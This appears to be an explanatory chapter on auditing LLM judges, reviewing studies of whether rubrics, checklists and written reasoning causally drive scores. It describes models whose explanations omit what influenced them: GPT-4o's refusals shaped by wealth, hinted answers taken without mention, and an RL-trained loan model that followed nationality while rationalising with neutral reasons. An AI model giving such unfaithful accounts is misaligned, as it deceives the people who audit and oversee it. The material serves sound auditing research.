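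To test a checklist, the auditor stops the judge just before the score, changes the checklist, and has the judge continue from the altered text. Suppose a judge gives the one-line tip about the wine stain 4 out of 10 and the fuller answer 8. When the auditor replaces the fuller answer's checklist with the tip's, the score is 6. The natural direct effect is 6 − 4 = 2 and the natural indirect effect through the checklist is 8 − 6 = 2, so the checklist accounts for half of the total effect of 4.

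An edit to a checklist is always complete, because the checklist then reads exactly as the auditor typed it. But the edit can be unnatural. A judge would hardly ever write "gives a method: false" next to an answer that gives one, and the contradiction may change how much the entry affects the score. Free-form reasons are harder to swap than checklists, because a remark such as "this is a single line" makes no sense beside a longer answer.

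### Flipping entries in a chemistry rubric

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 12 language models, using 1,233 student answers to chemistry questions. Each question came with a rubric of six to eight statements, for example that the student correctly cites reduced repulsion between electrons. The model marked each statement true or false and gave a grade equal to the number marked true. Because the grade is a count, every edited rubric has exactly one correct grade.

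In one case, Qwen-3 8B marked seven entries true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one of the seven to false, left the student's answer unchanged, and had the model write the grade again. It wrote 6, the correct grade for the edited entries.

Let $\hat m$ be the model's own rubric, $m^*$ the edited one, and $C$ the rule that turns a rubric into a grade. The model's grades before and after the edit are $\hat y$ and $\hat y^*$. Somov and colleagues measured how often

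$$\hat y = C(\hat m) \ \text{(before)}, \qquad \hat y^* = C(m^*) \ \text{(after)},$$

and how often both held for the same answer. They repeated the test on three other tasks. In one, models answered yes-or-no questions about each of 178 claims and then gave a verdict on the claim. In another, they wrote database-style queries to check 1,252 statements against tables. In the last, they traced the values of variables through 788 short programs to predict the output. These are the averages over the 12 models.

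| Task | Consistent before | Consistent after | Consistent both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Fact-checking | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Statements about tables | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Program output | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The researchers conclude from the gap between the first and last columns that written structures act as "influential context rather than stable causal mediators". But that gap makes the chemistry result look worse than it is. For Qwen-3 32B, the figure is 0.85 before the edit, 0.86 after it, and 0.75 for both times. The last figure is lower because a case counts only if the model is right both times. If errors before and after the edit were unrelated, we would expect 0.85 × 0.86 = 0.73. This model's grades therefore followed an edited rubric about as well as its own.

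The evidence that models bypass the written structure is much stronger for the programs. Qwen-3 32B was consistent with its own trace 66% of the time and with an edited trace only 27% of the time. For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, the figures were 74% and 17%. A capable model can work out the output from the program itself, and the larger Qwen models seem to have done so. Models can also often fact-check without a checklist, averaging 82% accuracy with none, compared with 27% in chemistry. They appear to rely on a written structure mainly when they need it to reach an answer.

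A judge that grades everyday answers for helpfulness is probably closer to the fact-checking case, because it can reach a verdict without a checklist. The results may not carry over directly, though. Somov and colleagues switched off Qwen-3's reasoning mode, and every model had to write its decision immediately after the edited text. A model with room to reason might follow the edit more often, or find grounds to override it. The models were also all open and well behind the strongest current systems.

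### Corrections, calculators and training

Some edits replaced a wrong rubric with the right one, and others introduced an error into a correct rubric. Most models followed the introduced errors more reliably than the corrections, especially in chemistry and on tables. A teacher who corrects a rubric may therefore not get a corrected grade.

Part of this asymmetry may come from the choice of cases, because the corrections involve only answers that the model had misjudged, and these are likely to be the harder ones. In the published example, Qwen-3 8B marked four rubric entries true but gave a grade of 6. The grade was therefore inconsistent with the rubric even before the correction, although the paper describes this rubric as supporting a 6. After the researchers corrected the rubric to two true entries, the model gave a 2.

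A model could also fail to follow an edit because it counts badly. To rule this out, Somov and colleagues had eight of the models pass the structure to an external calculator, which returned the decision. The gap then fell below 0.03 in most cases, though in chemistry it was still 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B. The size of the improvement is unclear because the starting gaps in this experiment differ from those in the main results. For Qwen-3 8B on fact-checking, for example, the gap is 0.63 in one and 0.41 in the other.

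The calculator also changes the system under test. The decision now depends only on what the model copies out, as in a concept bottleneck, so a small gap shows only that models can copy a list, not that they rely on it when they write the score themselves. The entries may also contain leakage, since a general impression of the answer could influence every one of them. Using the calculator lowered average accuracy from 59% to 50% on fact-checking, from 49% to 28% on tables and from 40% to 30% on programs, but barely changed it in chemistry.

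Stronger instructions had mixed effects. The researchers told models that somebody might have altered the structure and that they should treat it as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". On fact-checking, this raised the share of cases that were consistent both times from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 for Qwen-3 8B.

Training helped more in some cases. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favour the better of two responses without using a separate reward model. Here the better response followed the edited structure and the worse one kept the original decision. In chemistry, this raised the share consistent both times from 0.52 to 0.73 for Qwen-3 8B, but only from 0.27 to 0.29 for Llama-3.1 8B. On fact-checking, the same kind of training raised Qwen-3 8B's accuracy from 63% to 92% but left the share at about 0.3. So a model can become much more accurate without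 its decisions depending more on what it has written.

### Changing the criteria

An auditor can also edit the criteria, which the judge reads before it writes anything. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports such a test on 1,000 health conversations. The researchers kept each conversation and response fixed and had Mistral-7B rewrite the criterion to mean the opposite. A judge that applied the criterion would reverse its verdict every time. Gemma reversed only 16.8% of its verdicts, and Llama 32.2%. Mistral-7B is a small model and may have rewritten some criteria incorrectly, although the researchers checked the paired rubrics by hand.

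Written criteria still affect scores. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares different rubrics under the same judges and finds that a rubric's content influences strictness more than the choice of judge does. Irrelevant requirements can make a judge stricter overall even if the judge responds poorly to a particular criterion's meaning. In *Inside the Scorer* (2026), the effect of steering activations was also not specific. Steering along a rubric's direction changed essay scores for five of six rubrics, but by at most 0.03 points more than steering along a different rubric's direction.

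### Scores that can be predicted from their parts

Many judges give marks for several qualities of a text along with an overall score. In *What makes the whole?*, Bhat and Varma examined whether judges combine these marks into the score, using four language models, three prompts and four data sets of summaries, dialogues and essays. A formula based on the separate marks predicted the overall score with an $R^2$ of 0.755 to 0.934. After worsening one quality of a text at a time, they concluded that a score can be predictable from its parts without being causally sensitive to them.

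A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge's overall score is simply its general impression of a text. Its mark for each of five qualities is the same impression plus a random error with half the variance. Averaging the five marks shrinks the error to a tenth of the impression's variance, so

$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1+0.1} = 0.91.$$

But an auditor could change any of the marks without changing the overall score. The general impression causes both the marks and the score, just as accuracy caused both the ratings and the rewards in the 400-response log.

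Bhat and Varma also ranked the qualities by how much each seemed to contribute, and compared the judges' rankings with human ones. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between −0.07 and 0.20. The rubric's structure explained 17 times as much of the variation in how judges combined their marks as the choice of model did. A formula that neatly relates a judge's marks to its score may therefore describe the rubric better than how the judge reached the score.

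Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, use the same kind of formula to look for judges that depart from their rubrics. Their measure, schematic adherence, is the $R^2$ of a formula that predicts the overall verdict from the marks. They fit one formula with simple weights and another with squares and products of the marks, and keep the better result. They apply the measure to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions, with marks for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The table shows how much of the variation in verdicts the marks do not explain.

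| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures suggest, but don't prove, that much of the verdict comes from something other than the five marks. Under the rubric, judges had to consider how much each criterion should count in the question's domain, so correctness might count most for a proof and style for a poem. A formula with the same weights for every question cannot represent that, so some of the unexplained variation could come from judges following their instructions. Random error in the verdicts would also add to the unexplained variation.

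For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between marks was above 0.93, as we would expect if one general impression influenced them all. How much the marks explain also depends on when an analyst fits the formula. After the benchmark's usual conversion of verdicts into ratings, the marks explained about 99.8% of the variation. Editing a mark would be a better test than any of these formulas. An auditor could change the correctness mark from 5 to 1, have the judge continue, and see whether the verdict changes.

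### Labels that change the reasons

A judge's reasons may also depend on things that should not matter. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare two summaries of the same document, one written by a language model and one by an older system that extracts sentences from the source. The researchers kept the texts the same and varied the labels. The judges saw no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, or badges that sounded credible but carried no information. In a fifth condition, they saw swapped labels and were then told the correct ones.

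One of their measures is how much the explanation changed, counting only comparisons where swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged. A large change suggests that the label influenced the reasons even though it didn't decide the verdict. Some change is harmless, because different reasons can support the same verdict and a judge may word the same reason in several ways. Tapwal and colleagues nevertheless found that the explanations shifted substantially toward the labels and badges.

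Their remedy is to have the judge write notes on each criterion, with passages from the source, and lock the notes before it scores anything. This made judges markedly less sensitive to the labels. It also puts the reasons before the score, which is necessary if they are to mediate it. But if the judge can still see the summaries while scoring, the summaries can affect the score directly.

### Comparing effects with mentions

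In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of whether an explanation names the concepts that influenced an answer. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 had to choose the better candidate for a nursing job and picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it still picked the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

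The measure, causal concept faithfulness, compares two numbers for each concept in a question. The first is the concept's causal effect. A second language model rewrites the question so that only that concept changes, and the researchers measure how far the distribution of answers moves:

$$\text{effect}(x,C) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_k)\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the original question, $x_1,\dots,x_K$ are the rewritten versions, and $Y$ is the answer. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The second number is how often the model's explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question.

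One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which man is generally incompetent. These figures are for GPT-4o.

| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The explanations always cited a concept that had almost no effect on the answers and never cited the one that did affect them. The plain correlation is −0.50, but Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model pools information across questions. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose between the men, giving the question's ambiguity as its reason. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it frequently chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had evidently contributed to its refusal, perhaps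 through safety training, but the explanations omitted this.

Over 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. Over 30 medical exam questions, it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The intervals are too wide to rank the models. On the first set, GPT-3.5's runs from 0.42 to 1.00 and GPT-4o's from 0.24 to 0.86. Individual cases are more informative. In a question about a patient with signs of an eating disorder, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32). Claude's explanations never mentioned it but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

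An auditor could apply this method to an LLM judge by rewriting one property of a response at a time and comparing the change in the score distribution with the judge's stated reasons. The rewrites can have the side effects already described for edited text, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. The divergence also measures the size of the change in scores but not its direction, so a judge that praised brevity while rewarding length could still look faithful.

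A high correlation does not show that the written reasons caused the score. The reasons might describe the judge's preferences accurately but have no effect on its score. A concept can also affect a score through reasoning that never mentions it.

### Reasoning that carries an unmentioned hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, estimate natural direct and indirect effects with a model's written reasoning as the mediator. They start from a common test in which researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, its reasoning is counted as unfaithful. Three small models didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where they switched.

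Omitting the hint does not prevent the reasoning from carrying its effect. Let $x$ and $x_h$ be the question without and with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning the model writes in each case, and $p$ the probability of the hinted answer. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct effect} &= E[p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)]\\
\text{indirect effect} &= E[p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)].
\end{aligned}$$

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers removed the hint from the question but kept the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, although the analysis covered only reasoning classed as not mentioning the hint. Direct and indirect effects were often similar in size. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was in the question's metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger when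 black squares marked the suggested answer.

This is good evidence that the text affects the model's answer, but not that the reasons in it do. The researchers selected cases where the model had switched to the hinted answer, and its reasoning may state that answer before the final choice. Copying text that includes "the answer is B" would make B more likely regardless of the arguments before it. An auditor who tests a judge's reasons should therefore also try deleting any sentence that states the verdict.

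Another weak point is that a language model decided whether each text mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of the mentions that people found. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two other tests using only texts with none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions. Both tests support the view that the text can affect the answer. In one, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed up to 60% of the answers, depending on the model and hint.

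Some omissions may also be due to chance or brevity. When Gemma-3 4B had 16 attempts at each question with the professor hint, at least one explanation mentioned the professor in close to 90% of cases. Extra attempts made little difference for the other two hints in the small models.

Larger models gave mixed results. Llama-3.3 70B showed indirect effects for all three types of hint, but in Qwen-3 32B, with reasoning mode on, the reasoning written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer *less* likely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) also finds large differences between models. It classes most frontier models' reasoning as decorative because their answers rarely depend on individual steps, but for OpenAI's o4-mini, the steps were necessary in 74–88% of cases on five of six tasks. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a result for one judge holds for a judge built on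 another model.

### Would the mediation last?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reach a decision through its reasoning. *Do models say what they learn?*, a report of preliminary research, describes training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to assess loan applications. The reward favoured approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. After training, the recommendations followed nationality in about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, but the model never gave nationality as a reason.

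The reasoning changed to fit the decision. In one example, two applicants differed only in nationality, and each had expenses that exceeded their income by $1,090. The reasoning described this shortfall as a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American.

The researchers then took 1,200 cases where the reasoning did not mention nationality. They switched the nationality in the application, kept the old reasoning, and had the model write a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Switching nationality normally reverses almost every recommendation, so the direct effect was only about 15% and most of the effect went through the reasoning. But the shortfall cited in the reasoning was the same for both applicants, so it could not explain why one got the loan. The text therefore mediated the effect even though the concept it named did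 not, so an auditor would need to test the two separately in a reward model that writes reasons.

A commenter on the post argued that this was mediation "in only a weak sense". In the commenter's view, the model's decision is already set when it writes the reasoning, and it then takes the decision from that text because this is easier than finding one word in the application. Training didn't discourage this shortcut, since the reasoning always agreed with the applicant's nationality. The commenter suggested swapping the reasoning between Canadian and American applications during training, which should teach the model to ignore the reasoning, and expected longer or noisier training to weaken the mediation too.

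Andy Arditi, who ran the experiments and wrote the post, agreed with much of this but replied that the aim was to study what models naturally learn. The model could have learned to ignore its reasoning from the start, but it didn't. At the commenter's suggestion, Arditi also let the model add to the old reasoning before it answered. The share of unchanged recommendations fell from 85% to 75%. In some cases, one added sentence reversed the recommendation.

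Even if a model decides early, its text is still a mediator if the decision shapes the text and the text shapes the recommendation. The commenter's objection is more convincing as a warning about generalizing, because the 85% describes one model at one point in its training. The swapped training would reward a model for contradicting its written reasoning. The preference training by Somov and colleagues instead rewarded models for following edited text, and it made Qwen-3 8B's chemistry grades depend more on the rubric. Whether mediation lasts may therefore depend on which behavior the developer rewards, so an auditor should repeat the edits whenever the developer retrains the judge.
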